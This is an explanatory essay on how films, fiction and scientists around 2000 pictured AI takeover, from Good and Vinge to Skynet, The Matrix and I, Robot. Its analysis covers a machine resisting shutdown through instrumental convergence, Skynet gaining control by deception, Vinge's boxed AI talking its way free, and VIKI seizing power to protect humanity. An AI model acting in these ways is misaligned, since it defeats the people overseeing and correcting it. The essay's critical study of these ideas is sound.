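# Fears of AI takeover around 2000: how films, fiction and scientists pictured human extinction by machines

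## Where did the idea of machines ending humanity come from?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which machines rather than people hold decisive power over the future, whether or not people survive. Writers have imagined one for about a century, and by 2000 the idea had a mass audience. Between about 1997 and 2009, film-makers depicted a takeover in *The Matrix* (1999) and *Terminator 3* (2003), and the roboticist Hans Moravec, the software engineer Bill Joy and the physicist Stephen Hawking each told the public that machines might really displace humanity.

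An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A large enough asteroid would qualify, and a takeover usually would too, since people who survived it might never regain control of their future. Superintelligence means a machine far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Wilks (2019), lecturing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the definition, pointed out that computers had long outperformed people in narrow domains such as arithmetic and chess, so skill in one domain is not enough. "Intelligence explosion" refers to the idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated improvement.

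Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Around 2000 people often quoted it as a doubling of computing power every 18 months, and forecasters such as Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil built timetables on trends of this kind. Over thirty years, doubling every two years multiplies the starting figure by about 33,000, and doubling every 18 months by about a million.

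### Artificial servants before the computer

*The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces stories about artificial servants back to the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help in his forge. Most of the Greek stories expressed hopes for a servant who always obeys or a soldier who never tires. Later stories showed more suspicion. Medieval rumour held that the scholar Roger Bacon had a bronze head that could answer any question, and such tales tend to end with somebody destroying the head. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) then set the pattern for stories about creations that rise against their makers, although Shelley's creature is made of flesh rather than machinery.

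The Czech writer Karel Čapek extended the threat from one family, as in *Frankenstein*, to the whole species in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*. A factory sells artificial workers in huge numbers, governments arm them, and they revolt and kill every human but one. The play also introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word that the Open University translates as "drudgery" or "servitude". The fear of machines ending humanity therefore began as a fear of a labouring class in revolt, and Cave and Dihal place it in the context of the revolutions and mechanised warfare of the time.

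### Good's argument

Čapek's robots win because they outnumber humans. The idea that machines might win by being more intelligent came from the people building the first computers. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

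I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the reasoning. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper with a 1965 copyright that many writers date to that year, argued roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
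3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. The result is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. A machine that outdoes every engineer can, by definition, design a better machine than an engineer could, but each round of redesign may gain less than the one before. Suppose the first round adds ten units of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before: 10, then 5, then 2.5. The total gain never passes twenty, however many rounds follow. An explosion requires sustained gains and progressively shorter rounds, and the definition in step 1 doesn't guarantee either.

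The argument also contains no hostile machine. The only danger is in the proviso at the end of step 5, and Good did not conclude that anyone should stop work on ultraintelligent machines. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, the historian Powell (2023) notes that Good did mention that the human race might become redundant, but spent most of the paper on theories that might help to build the machine.

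### Computers on screen, and a poll of computer scientists

Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the ship's computer, HAL 9000, murders most of the crew. HAL threatens one spaceship, while in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) the whole world is at stake. An American computer that controls nuclear missiles joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the weapons to force people to obey. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) describes the plot as an AI that imprisons humanity to end conflict. People survive but no longer make any important decisions, which makes *Colossus* a purer case of takeover than many films in which more people die. In *WarGames* (1983) a teenager breaks into a Pentagon computer and starts what looks like a game, and the machine tries to launch real missiles. It does this to win the game, not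 out of malice, and stops when it learns from playing noughts and crosses against itself many times that some games have no winner.

Computer scientists had by then answered a survey on the question. In June 1972 Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, gathered a small group, nearly all from the field, at a villa on Lake Como to discuss its social implications. Powell found in the archives that Michie handed out a questionnaire to be filled in on the first day and again on the last, and afterwards sent the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists. Michie (1973) published the larger group's answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*.

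One survey question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of the respondents called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a roughly even split between people who expected human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. Most respondents also thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy, so a good number must have expected this benefit while also considering the risk of takeover substantial or worse.

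This is thin evidence. Michie gave no exact counts for the takeover question and did not say how many of the 67 skipped it, and "substantial" might mean a 5% chance to one person and 50% to another. Still, close to half of the specialists who answered put the risk above negligible twelve years before the first Terminator film, so their concern did not come from Skynet, the military network that turns on humanity in that series.

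Powell lists dangers that the group wrote down during its discussions at Lake Como, including losing control because people could not understand complex systems, help for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. Michie's article describes city dwellers who come to depend on automatic networks for electricity, traffic, police and banking that nobody fully understands any more, but none of these scenarios involves a machine rebelling. The group then signed a conclusion that called for no action, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that it was too early to speculate. Powell suspects that the group was cautious partly because a hostile government review was threatening Michie's funding at the time.

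### Vinge's singularity

In the 1990s Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put dates on the argument. He had first published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The full version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), was written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. It predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "the human era" would end shortly after. Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which existing models of the future stop working because something more intelligent than people is driving events. He named four ways it could come about: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.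 He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Those dates rested mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, so they depended on how far computers still had to go. Vinge acknowledged that people disagreed about this. At a workshop in 1992, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the shortfall might be as much as ten billionfold. If hardware doubles in power every 18 months, it closes the first gap in 15 years, by 2007, and the second in about 50, by 2042. Nobody could settle which estimate of the brain was right, and the later date falls outside Vinge's own window. He allowed that the singularity might never come if the pessimists were right, and that the software would probably take many false starts.

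Vinge thought Good's hope for a docile machine was misplaced. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines and examining their results safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do, so that one minute for them gives you almost two years. Sooner or later you would offer "helpful advice" that would also set you free. Vinge doubted built-in rules as well. The best-known model was Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which required robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. Vinge expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that economic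 and military competition would favour the rivals.

Physical extinction was one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening. Vinge also imagined larger minds keeping minds of roughly human ability inside them to do menial work. He admitted that he had only analogies to support all this. His point about competition is the strongest part of the essay because it requires no theory of superhuman minds, only the familiar observation that states and firms dislike falling behind.

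### Hopes and fears in pairs

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found hope and fear more evenly balanced in English-language Western narratives about AI than the stories so far might suggest. They sorted these narratives into four pairs, each made up of a hope and a corresponding fear. The table follows the wording of *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) and adds a story that loosely fits each pair.

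| Hope | Fear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI might let people live far longer, even forever | Inhumanity: people might become more machine than human | In a tale told about René Descartes, the philosopher replaces his dead daughter with a clockwork copy, and horrified sailors throw it overboard |
| Ease: machines might take over everyday tasks | Obsolescence: people might rely on machines too much and lose their place to them | E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which humanity depends on one vast machine until it fails |
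| Gratification: AI might become the perfect friend | Alienation: people might prefer machines to each other | E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), whose hero falls in love with an automaton |
| Dominance: AI might provide smarter weapons | Uprising: computers might become more powerful than people | Skynet, built for defence |

A takeover belongs most obviously in the last row. Skynet illustrates that row's pairing, since the military wants a more powerful weapon and that power makes the weapon dangerous. Cave and Dihal trace the tension to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". But the row on ease can also lead to a takeover. If people hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, machines may hold decisive power without an uprising, which is close to what Michie feared for the cities. Both cases concern who has control. The Royal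 Society describes an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles that found control, or the loss of it, to be a recurring motif in films about AI.

### What machines could do around 2000

Real machines of the period could do nothing close to this. Their most famous success came in May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. It used a basic method that Michie had described in 1973. The program looks ahead through possible moves and replies as far as it can, scores each position where it stops, and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, on chips that IBM had designed for the purpose. It could not play draughts or hold a conversation, and a member of the IBM team had to move its pieces.

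The robots that people could buy were even simpler. Furby, a talking toy released in 1998, seemed to learn English from its owner but actually introduced words from a built-in list over time. Sony's robot dog AIBO, on sale from 1999, could walk and chase a coloured ball. The Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that the American company iRobot launched in 2002, had no map of the room. It drove in spirals and straight lines, turned when it bumped into something, and covered the floor largely by chance.

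One machine could beat Kasparov while another could barely find its way round a sofa, and Michie had explained why a quarter of a century earlier. He wrote that everyone is a grandmaster at walking and handling objects after a lifetime of unnoticed practice, and so everyone mistakes these skills for simple ones. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, he explained, worked in a world so orderly that a few equations could describe it. A trip to the tobacconist is much harder, because the stairs may be blocked, the front door may be locked, and no programmer can list every possibility in advance. Nearly thirty years later, the Roomba dealt with stairs by using a sensor that made it back away from the edge.

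## What happens in the Skynet story, and how plausible is it?

The makers of the Terminator films ignored the gap between a computer that can beat Kasparov and a vacuum cleaner that bumps into the sofa. Skynet, their military network, can plan a world war, and its robots can climb stairs. Four films had told its story by 2009. James Cameron directed *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), and other directors made *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) and *Terminator Salvation* (2009). Pieced together, the plot runs like this:

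1. The American military gives a computer network control of its weapons.
2. The network becomes self-aware.
3. Its operators panic and try to switch it off.
4. It starts a nuclear war, which survivors call Judgment Day.
5. Automated factories build fighting machines for it.
6. The machines hunt the survivors, who organise under a leader called John Connor and eventually win.

The time travel plot, which takes up most of the screen time, starts at the end of this chain, when Skynet is losing. Skynet sends a robot assassin, a Terminator, into the past to kill Connor's mother before he is born, and Connor sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Nobody defends the time travel as a forecast, but people do argue about how plausible the rest of the story is.

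Many people have seen the Skynet story. *Terminator 2* (1991) took about $520 million worldwide, and *Terminator 3* took about $433 million, which made it the seventh-highest-grossing film of 2003. Ticket prices rose between the two films, so the fall in revenue understates the fall in audience. Dividing North American takings by the average American ticket price gives roughly 49 million tickets for *Terminator 2* and 25 million for *Terminator 3*. These counts include repeat visits, leave out viewings on video and television, and don't measure whether viewers believed the story.

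### How the story changed

Cameron told the BFI, in *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, that the film came from a fever dream he had in Rome in 1981, of a chrome skeleton emerging from a fire. So he started with a killer robot and then needed a future that could have produced one. He also recalled thinking at the time that nuclear war was "very possible, even likely, given enough time".

Cameron's July 1982 treatment, *Terminator*, is a prose outline for the screenplay. It describes a future in which a computer controls bombers and missiles carrying nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The computer decides, without being threatened, that humans are obsolete and that it will replace them with something better. Robots in automated factories build patrol machines, which round up survivors and kill them in camps. Cameron calls the regime a "cybernetic Reich", and the imagery draws more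 on the Nazi genocide than on computing.

EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* connects the film with President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles using advanced technology. The initiative may well have influenced how audiences understood the film, but it can't have inspired the plot, because Reagan announced it in March 1983, eight months after the date on the treatment.

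Cameron had changed the motive by the time the film came out in 1984. In it, Reese explains that the network saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side. He doesn't mention anyone trying to switch it off. The 1991 sequel added that detail, which many people remember as part of the original story, and a timetable. Computers made by the company Cyberdyne fly stealth bombers with a perfect record, Congress passes a funding bill, and Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997. It becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August. When its operators try to shut it down, it fires missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian reply to destroy its enemies at home.

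In the *Terminator 2* screenplay, quoted in a text hosted by the digital-art organisation Rhizome, 3 billion people die. The world's population in 1997 was a little under 6 billion, so about half of humanity survives the day. Humanity comes very close to extinction in this story, the most famous about machines ending the world, but recovers after Connor's side wins in 2029 and ends Skynet's takeover.

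| Film | When the war starts | Why it starts | Worldwide takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* (1984) | A few years after 1984 | The network sees all people as a threat | Over $78 million |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | 29 August 1997 | Operators try to switch Skynet off | About $520 million |
| *Terminator 3* (2003) | The early 2000s, on the day the film ends | The military sets Skynet to destroy a virus that is really Skynet | About $433 million |
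| *Terminator Salvation* (2009) | After 2003 and before 2018 | Skynet sees people as a threat to its existence | About $371 million |

In the second film, Cyberdyne's engineers develop Skynet by taking apart a chip from the first Terminator, which Skynet sent back from the future. Nobody ever has to invent the crucial technology, so the films skip the question of how anyone could build such a machine, which occupied Good and Vinge.

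*Terminator Salvation* (2009) takes place in 2018, in the middle of the war. Shutting Skynet down was the humans' one hope in the 1991 film, and here their commanders discover a signal that seems to shut the machines down. But Skynet has planted the signal, and uses it to find and destroy the submarine that serves as their headquarters.

### A virus with no core

The third film, *Terminator 3*, appeared more than a decade after the Cold War ended, and it no longer houses Skynet in a bunker. A virus is spreading through the world's computers and the military can't stop it, so the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presses the general in charge of Skynet to use it against the virus. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the virus as Skynet's trick for getting the military to grant it autonomy. Connor heads for a mountain base to blow up Skynet's core, but finds only an old fallout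 shelter. Skynet has no core because it is software running on ordinary computers all over the world.

In the 1991 film, people give Skynet control of the weapons before it becomes self-aware. In the 2003 film, Skynet is already self-aware and gets control of them by deception. The later version is closer to what AI researchers worry about, which is a system that hides what it is doing until it no longer needs anyone's permission.

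Real events had made the idea easy to believe by showing anyone who followed the news that software could spread faster than people could respond. In July 2001, a month after the screenwriters joined the project, a worm called Code Red, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. In January 2003, between filming and release, another worm called Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes and knocked out cash machines.

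But Slammer was only 376 bytes long, so a home connection sending 128,000 bits a second could pass it on in about a fortieth of a second. A one-gigabyte program would have taken about 17 hours on the same line. A mind spread over thousands of such computers would also have to send messages along those lines every time one part needed a result from another. The worms proved that small programs could spread quickly, but they didn't prove that a large one could think while spread out. Today's big AI models do run across thousands of chips, but the chips sit close together in data centres, where somebody can cut the power.

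The missiles were also harder to reach than the film suggests. In 2003 part of the system that coordinated American nuclear forces still ran on 1970s IBM computers that used eight-inch floppy disks, and a virus in an office network had no obvious way into it. In the film, the generals make the connection themselves, so this part of the story depends more on people than on computers.

### Would anyone give a computer the missiles?

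There were good reasons not to let computers decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In November 1979, a training program loaded by mistake showed American commanders a full-scale Soviet attack, and the following June a faulty chip produced more false warnings. Both times, officers checked other sensors and did not launch a counterattack. David Parnas, a software engineer on the computing panel for Reagan's missile shield, resigned in 1985 because he didn't think its software could be trustworthy enough, as Reynolds (2023) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Soviet Union automated more. Its Perimeter system, in service from the mid-1980s, could pass on launch orders if nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still made the final decision.

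The films show two believable reasons why people might give a machine control, a good record and a crisis. In *Terminator 2*, Congress trusts Skynet because computer-flown bombers have performed perfectly. In *Terminator 3*, the general has doubts but gives way in an emergency. The bombers' record is weaker evidence than it looks, because on an ordinary flight the computer and its commanders have the same goal. Even years of flawless flights are little evidence of what the computer would do if its commanders decided to switch it off.

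Reynolds expects something less dramatic than an act of Congress. Military AI mostly sorts data, suggests targets and supports decisions, and references to Terminators distract from these uses. Startup Daily's *How The Terminator is shaping our concerns about AI, 40 years on*, republished from The Conversation, notes that American officials have ruled out letting AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons. It also reports that some researchers think people tend to believe whatever a computer tells them. A commander who approves every AI recommendation has lost most of their control, even though they still have formal authority and no bill has passed.

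### Does Skynet hate people?

Many people who discuss the films assume that Skynet hates humanity. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*, and ridiculed stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity". The Startup Daily article reassures readers that today's armed drones "don't hate us as Skynet does".

skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who claims no expertise in AI, went back to the dialogue and found no hatred in it. In 1984 Skynet regards people as a threat, and in 1991 it reacts to an attempt to switch it off. Piper's description fits Cameron's unfilmed treatment much better than the films that people saw.

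There is a serious argument that a computer like Skynet would resist being switched off, though not that it would hate people. Suppose a computer's only goal is to stop missiles from reaching the United States. It calculates that it would stop 99 of every 100 attacks, while the officers who replaced it would stop 90. Switching it off would let nine more attacks through, so the computer has a reason to stay on even if it has no wish to live. The same holds if its goal is to run a railway or forecast the weather, because it can do nothing more towards its goal once it is off. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the way very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument an influential form in 2008, seventeen years after the release of *Terminator 2*.

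The argument doesn't need the most memorable part of the plot either, the moment at 2.14 a.m. when Skynet becomes self-aware. A machine can avoid being switched off without any inner experience, as long as its model of the world includes itself and what the switch does.

Even so, a reason to stay on is not in itself a reason to kill 3 billion people. Whether a machine has reason to resist being shut down depends on how much resisting would help or harm its own goal. If Skynet's goal were to protect Americans, provoking a Russian strike on America would defeat it. The plot only works if Skynet's goal gives people little or no weight. skluug similarly summarises the real risk as the possibility that AI becomes more powerful than people and does not share their goals. The films never explain how Skynet came to have the wrong goal. Researchers spend much of their effort on this problem, because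 developers can usually train a machine only towards something they can measure, which may differ from what they want.

War is also a strange way for a computer to protect itself. Skynet needs power stations, communication lines and spare parts, but it brings nuclear missiles down on the country that supplies them. The computer in *Colossus* had a better plan, which was to threaten to fire its missiles and keep its human staff. The 1991 story partly explains Skynet's attack, since the operators are already trying to shut it down and the missiles are the means it has available. In the 2003 version, Skynet spreads before it attacks, which is much more consistent with trying to keep itself running.

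### How fast could it happen?

Reese says the network decided humanity's fate in a microsecond. The Cray X-MP, one of the fastest computers of 1984, completed about a hundred clock cycles in that time, barely enough for a simple calculation. Reese is a soldier using a figure of speech, and the plot would work just as well if Skynet took several hours to decide.

In the 1991 film, Skynet learns "at a geometric rate". Geometric growth means multiplying by the same factor in each period, so the pace depends on how long the period is. Skynet becomes self-aware 25 days after going online. By then it would be about 12 times as capable if its ability doubled every week, but over 33 million times as capable if it doubled every day. Computing power, doubling every 18 months, would take more than 37 years to grow that much.

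According to skluug, the film is a fairly faithful picture of a "fast takeoff", in which a single system quickly becomes able to endanger everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Nick Bostrom are the thinkers most associated with that scenario. A fast takeoff requires the sustained gains that Good's argument assumed but didn't prove, and the film offers no mechanism beyond learning. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described slower routes to takeover, which would have no single date like the film's day in August. In these, society comes to rely on many AI systems that seek influence for their own ends and then fail together.

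Fast thinking doesn't speed up physical processes, either. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a factory takes years to build.

### Factories, robot soldiers and the human resistance

The factories are the weakest part of the story. In Cameron's treatment, robots build the patrol machines, but they would still need ore, electricity and chips, all of which depended on human workers in 1997. The first film partly addresses the problem by having Skynet keep some survivors alive as slave labour. A machine that planned ahead would secure its factories before attacking, and might then not need to attack at all. The dangerous period could therefore look peaceful and prosperous, with people willingly building the machines because they were useful.

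Reese explains that some Terminators have living skin, sweat and bad breath so that they can get inside human hideouts, which is sensible. But a walking metal skeleton is a poor design for killing large numbers of people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, imagines swarms of tiny quadcopters, each carrying a small explosive charge. He calls them "cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction". The Startup Daily article reports that Russell's main worry is how well such weapons might follow orders. They would be terrible in human hands even if no computer went rogue.

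In Cameron's treatment, the computer controls germs and chemical weapons, and most of its soldiers don't breathe, so these weapons wouldn't harm them. It could stay in its bunkers and kill people with disease. Cameron has it send tanks with searchlights instead, which is less deadly but gives the hero an enemy he can fight.

This also explains why the resistance can win. As skluug points out, the war is a broadly fair fight, and the machines never do anything especially clever, so Connor outgenerals them. A superintelligence should not lose a war to a human commander. Skynet as filmed is closer to an average general with excellent equipment, because a film needs people to stand a chance. If critics object to *Terminator* because a real superintelligence would be cleverer, skluug replies, they should honestly describe the danger as "worse than Terminator".

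### Do the films mislead?

At a public event about AI on screen, which Curtin describes in *Apocalypse Delayed*, the Caltech computing professor Yisong Yue said that AI might cause a lot of harm, but that the way it did so "will not be anything like what's in these movies". In a 2024 review of *The Terminator*, Reason went further and argued that the film's AI is at odds with reality and that experts find homicidal AI "remote at best". That was a poor summary of expert opinion even then. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

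Yue's point is harder to dismiss, because somebody who learned about AI from these films would watch for the wrong things, such as a weapons network, a sudden awakening and an army of robots. They might overlook the targeting software that Reynolds describes, or a company that hands over its decisions one at a time because the machine makes better ones.

skluug's answer is that this is not what people mean when they ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator*. They want to know whether machines might really wipe out humanity, and a researcher who thinks so should say yes. Answering "no" and then describing powerful machines that turn on people leaves the listener confused, or suspicious. An article by the journalist Dylan Matthews in Vox shows how this can go wrong. It promised that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than the Terminator, and presented Christiano's influence-seeking machines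 as masters of persuasion. Christiano replied that influence included control of the military, and was in fact a central example.

That reply brings Christiano's scenario closer to Skynet than the headline suggested, but it doesn't make the order of events in the first two films plausible. Cameron's Skynet goes to war on its first day and builds its industry afterwards, in the ruins. By the instrumental argument, a machine that needs to stay on has good reason to avoid a war until it can do without the people who run the power stations. *Terminator 3* comes closest to this of the four films. Its Skynet is already running on computers around the world before it fires a missile, and the military has switched it on to solve a problem that Skynet itself had created.

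## What other endings did films and novels imagine?

Skynet tries to kill or enslave anyone who might threaten it. Between 1999 and 2009, writers also imagined machines that farmed people, governed them for their own good, hunted them through space or outlived them. Most of these stories count as takeovers because machines hold decisive power for at least part of them. Of the works in the table, only *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* ends with humanity extinct.

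| Work | What happens to people | What starts the trouble | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Matrix* and its sequels (1999–2003) | Machines keep most of humanity asleep in a simulated world | People persecute the machines, then bomb them | A truce |
| *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) | People die out and their robots remain | The film doesn't explain | Machines inherit the Earth |
| *Prey* (2002) | Swarms of tiny machines kill some people and infect others | A company loses control of its product | The narrator destroys the swarms |
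| *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002) | Machines enslave people on many planets | Human conquerors leave too much to an AI | People retake a ruined Earth, and the war goes on |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (2003–2009) | Machines kill billions and chase about 50,000 survivors | People build machines as workers and soldiers | The survivors settle down with some of the machines |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | Robots confine people to their homes | A computer reinterprets a safety rule | A human victory |

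### Captivity in *The Matrix*

In the Wachowskis' film *The Matrix*, a programmer called Neo learns that his city is a computer simulation. His real body lies in a pod in a power station, where machines feed him and draw off his heat and electricity. Morpheus, who leads a crew of escaped humans, explains that people built AI early in the twenty-first century and then fought a war with it. He doesn't know who struck first, but he knows that people darkened the sky, hoping the machines would stop working without sunlight.

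The power station makes no physical sense. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules and gives them off over the day at an average of 97 watts, about what an old-fashioned light bulb uses. The machines would get more energy by burning the food. Morpheus mentions that they also have a form of fusion, so they hardly need people. The captivity is easier to understand as the outcome of a war, and the Wachowskis told the history of that war in *The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of nine animated shorts.

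One story in *The Animatrix* begins with a robot servant, B1-66ER, whose owner wants to scrap it. The robot kills him and a mechanic, and explains in court that it did not want to die. It loses the case, and governments set out to destroy every robot. The surviving robots set up their own nation, Zero One, in the desert, and its industries do so well that the world's stock markets crash. The machines apply to join the United Nations, which turns them down and blockades them. In Collar's synopsis, the second half of the story opens with the UN dropping nuclear bombs on Zero One. Radiation barely affects the machines, and they conquer one country after another.

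The animators modelled scenes of the purge on Tiananmen Square and the Holocaust, and the robot's name looks like "Bigger", the black defendant in Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*. The machines clearly stand for a persecuted people. But the narrator is an archive belonging to the machines, a detail viewers might miss, so this is the winners' account of the war. Even in that account, Zero One was on its way to dominating the world economy before the bombing began. A government would have had reason to worry about that even if every robot meant well.

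The sequels make the captivity more complete. *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003) earned about $740 million worldwide, far more than *Terminator 3* in the same year. In the film, Neo discovers that the machines allow the last free city, Zion, to exist as an outlet for the few people who reject the simulation, and that they have already destroyed it five times. The third film ends in a truce. A program called Smith has escaped the machines' control and is copying itself over everyone in the simulation, and Neo offers to stop it in exchange for peace. Thompson (2015), on a University of Maryland course blog, reads Neo as someone who has fused human and machine "to become the salvation of both". But the peace favors the machines. People who want to leave the simulation may now do so, but the machines still run it and can break the agreement whenever they like.

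### How VIKI gets from protecting people to ruling them

*I, Robot* takes place in Chicago in 2035, where people trust household robots because every one of them has the Three Laws built in. Del Spooner, a detective who does not trust them, investigates the death of the scientist who designed them. He finds that VIKI, the manufacturer's central computer, has used a permanent network link to take over the newest model. The robots impose a curfew on several cities. VIKI insists that it is still following the Three Laws, and its reasoning comes to this:

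1. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. People fight wars, poison the planet and keep finding new ways to destroy themselves. If robots do nothing, people will come to harm.
3. So robots must act.
4. People will order them to stop. The Second Law requires obedience only where an order doesn't conflict with the First, so the robots may ignore such orders.
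5. Some people will resist and get hurt, but this is a smaller harm than the end of humanity.
6. So robots should take control.

Step 5 is the problem, because the First Law protects "a human being" and makes no exception for a minority whose suffering would help everyone else. Mukerji, in *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, can't see how VIKI could reach its conclusion from the Three Laws alone. He thinks it must be acting on a further law, ranked above the others, that protects humanity as a whole, though nobody in the film mentions one. Grau (2009), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, says VIKI's reasoning sounds utilitarian. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest net happiness, counting everyone it affects.

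Mukerji is right that the laws don't lead to VIKI's conclusion, but they don't lead to any other conclusion either when every option harms somebody. In Salon's *Mean machines* (2004), Dylan Evans gave the example of a robot guarding a terrorist who has planted a bomb. The robot breaks the First Law whether it tortures the prisoner to find the bomb or lets the bomb's victims die. Ranking the three laws doesn't settle the matter, because the conflict is within one of them. Designers would have to add something to decide such cases, and counting the people harmed is the obvious candidate.

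Counting lives becomes dangerous when extinction is one of the possible outcomes. Suppose VIKI expects its takeover to kill 10,000 people. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average, eight times as many as the takeover would kill. VIKI estimates the risk itself, and an error of one in 100,000 would be enough to make the takeover seem justified.

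Grau is more sympathetic to VIKI than most viewers are, and notes that the film gives them no reason to think VIKI's forecast is wrong. If humanity is about to destroy itself, it isn't obvious why viewers should want Spooner to win. Grau also points out that the robots are not shown killing anyone as they take control, and that one of them claims to be trying to avoid human losses. This is generous to VIKI, because Spooner finds the head of the company strangled in his office, and two truckloads of robots attacked Spooner's car earlier in the film.

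Spooner's grudge comes from a car accident in which a robot could save either him or a young girl from drowning. It chose him because he had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. Grau considers whether the robot miscalculated, since the girl had more life ahead of her. But if Spooner had 45 years left and the girl 70, trying to save him was worth about 20 expected years and trying to save her about 8, so years of life alone don't support that objection. Grau thinks Spooner really objects to the robot calculating at all. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point when he said that a man who rescues his wife from danger only after checking that morality permits it has had "one thought too many".

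Asimov had used VIKI's premise half a century earlier, although he had set out to avoid the standard plot in which a robot destroys its maker. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) includes his account of why he rejected that plot. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, four computers manage the world economy. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist who also appears in the film, works out that they have been quietly damaging the careers of people who oppose them. When a politician protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never really had one, and she is rather pleased that the machines are in control. *The Zeroth Law of Robotics and the Robot Unconscious* traces the film's suspense to the law Calvin states in this story, that no machine may harm humanity or allow it to come to harm.

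That is also a takeover, though without a curfew or robots in the street, and Asimov doesn't reverse it. He was less comfortable with the idea by the time he wrote *Robots and Empire* (1985). In that novel, a robot called Giskard lets an enemy make the Earth slowly uninhabitable because it believes this will drive people to settle the galaxy and so benefit humanity. Giskard can't be certain, and the uncertainty destroys its brain, whereas VIKI never doubts its forecast.

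Reviewers disagreed about how much of Asimov was left in the film. Christianity Today noted that a book of logic puzzles had become a regular Will Smith action movie. The blog post *Wasn't Sonny the Drunk Robot on Mercury Who Sang Gilbert & Sullivan Tunes?* (2004) called the film a crude approximation of an Asimov story, but far closer to one than the trailer had suggested. The script's history supports both views. Jeff Vintar wrote it in 1995 as an unrelated murder mystery called *Hardwired*, with VIKI already in it, and added the Three Laws after the studio decided to use Asimov's title.

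### The "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign

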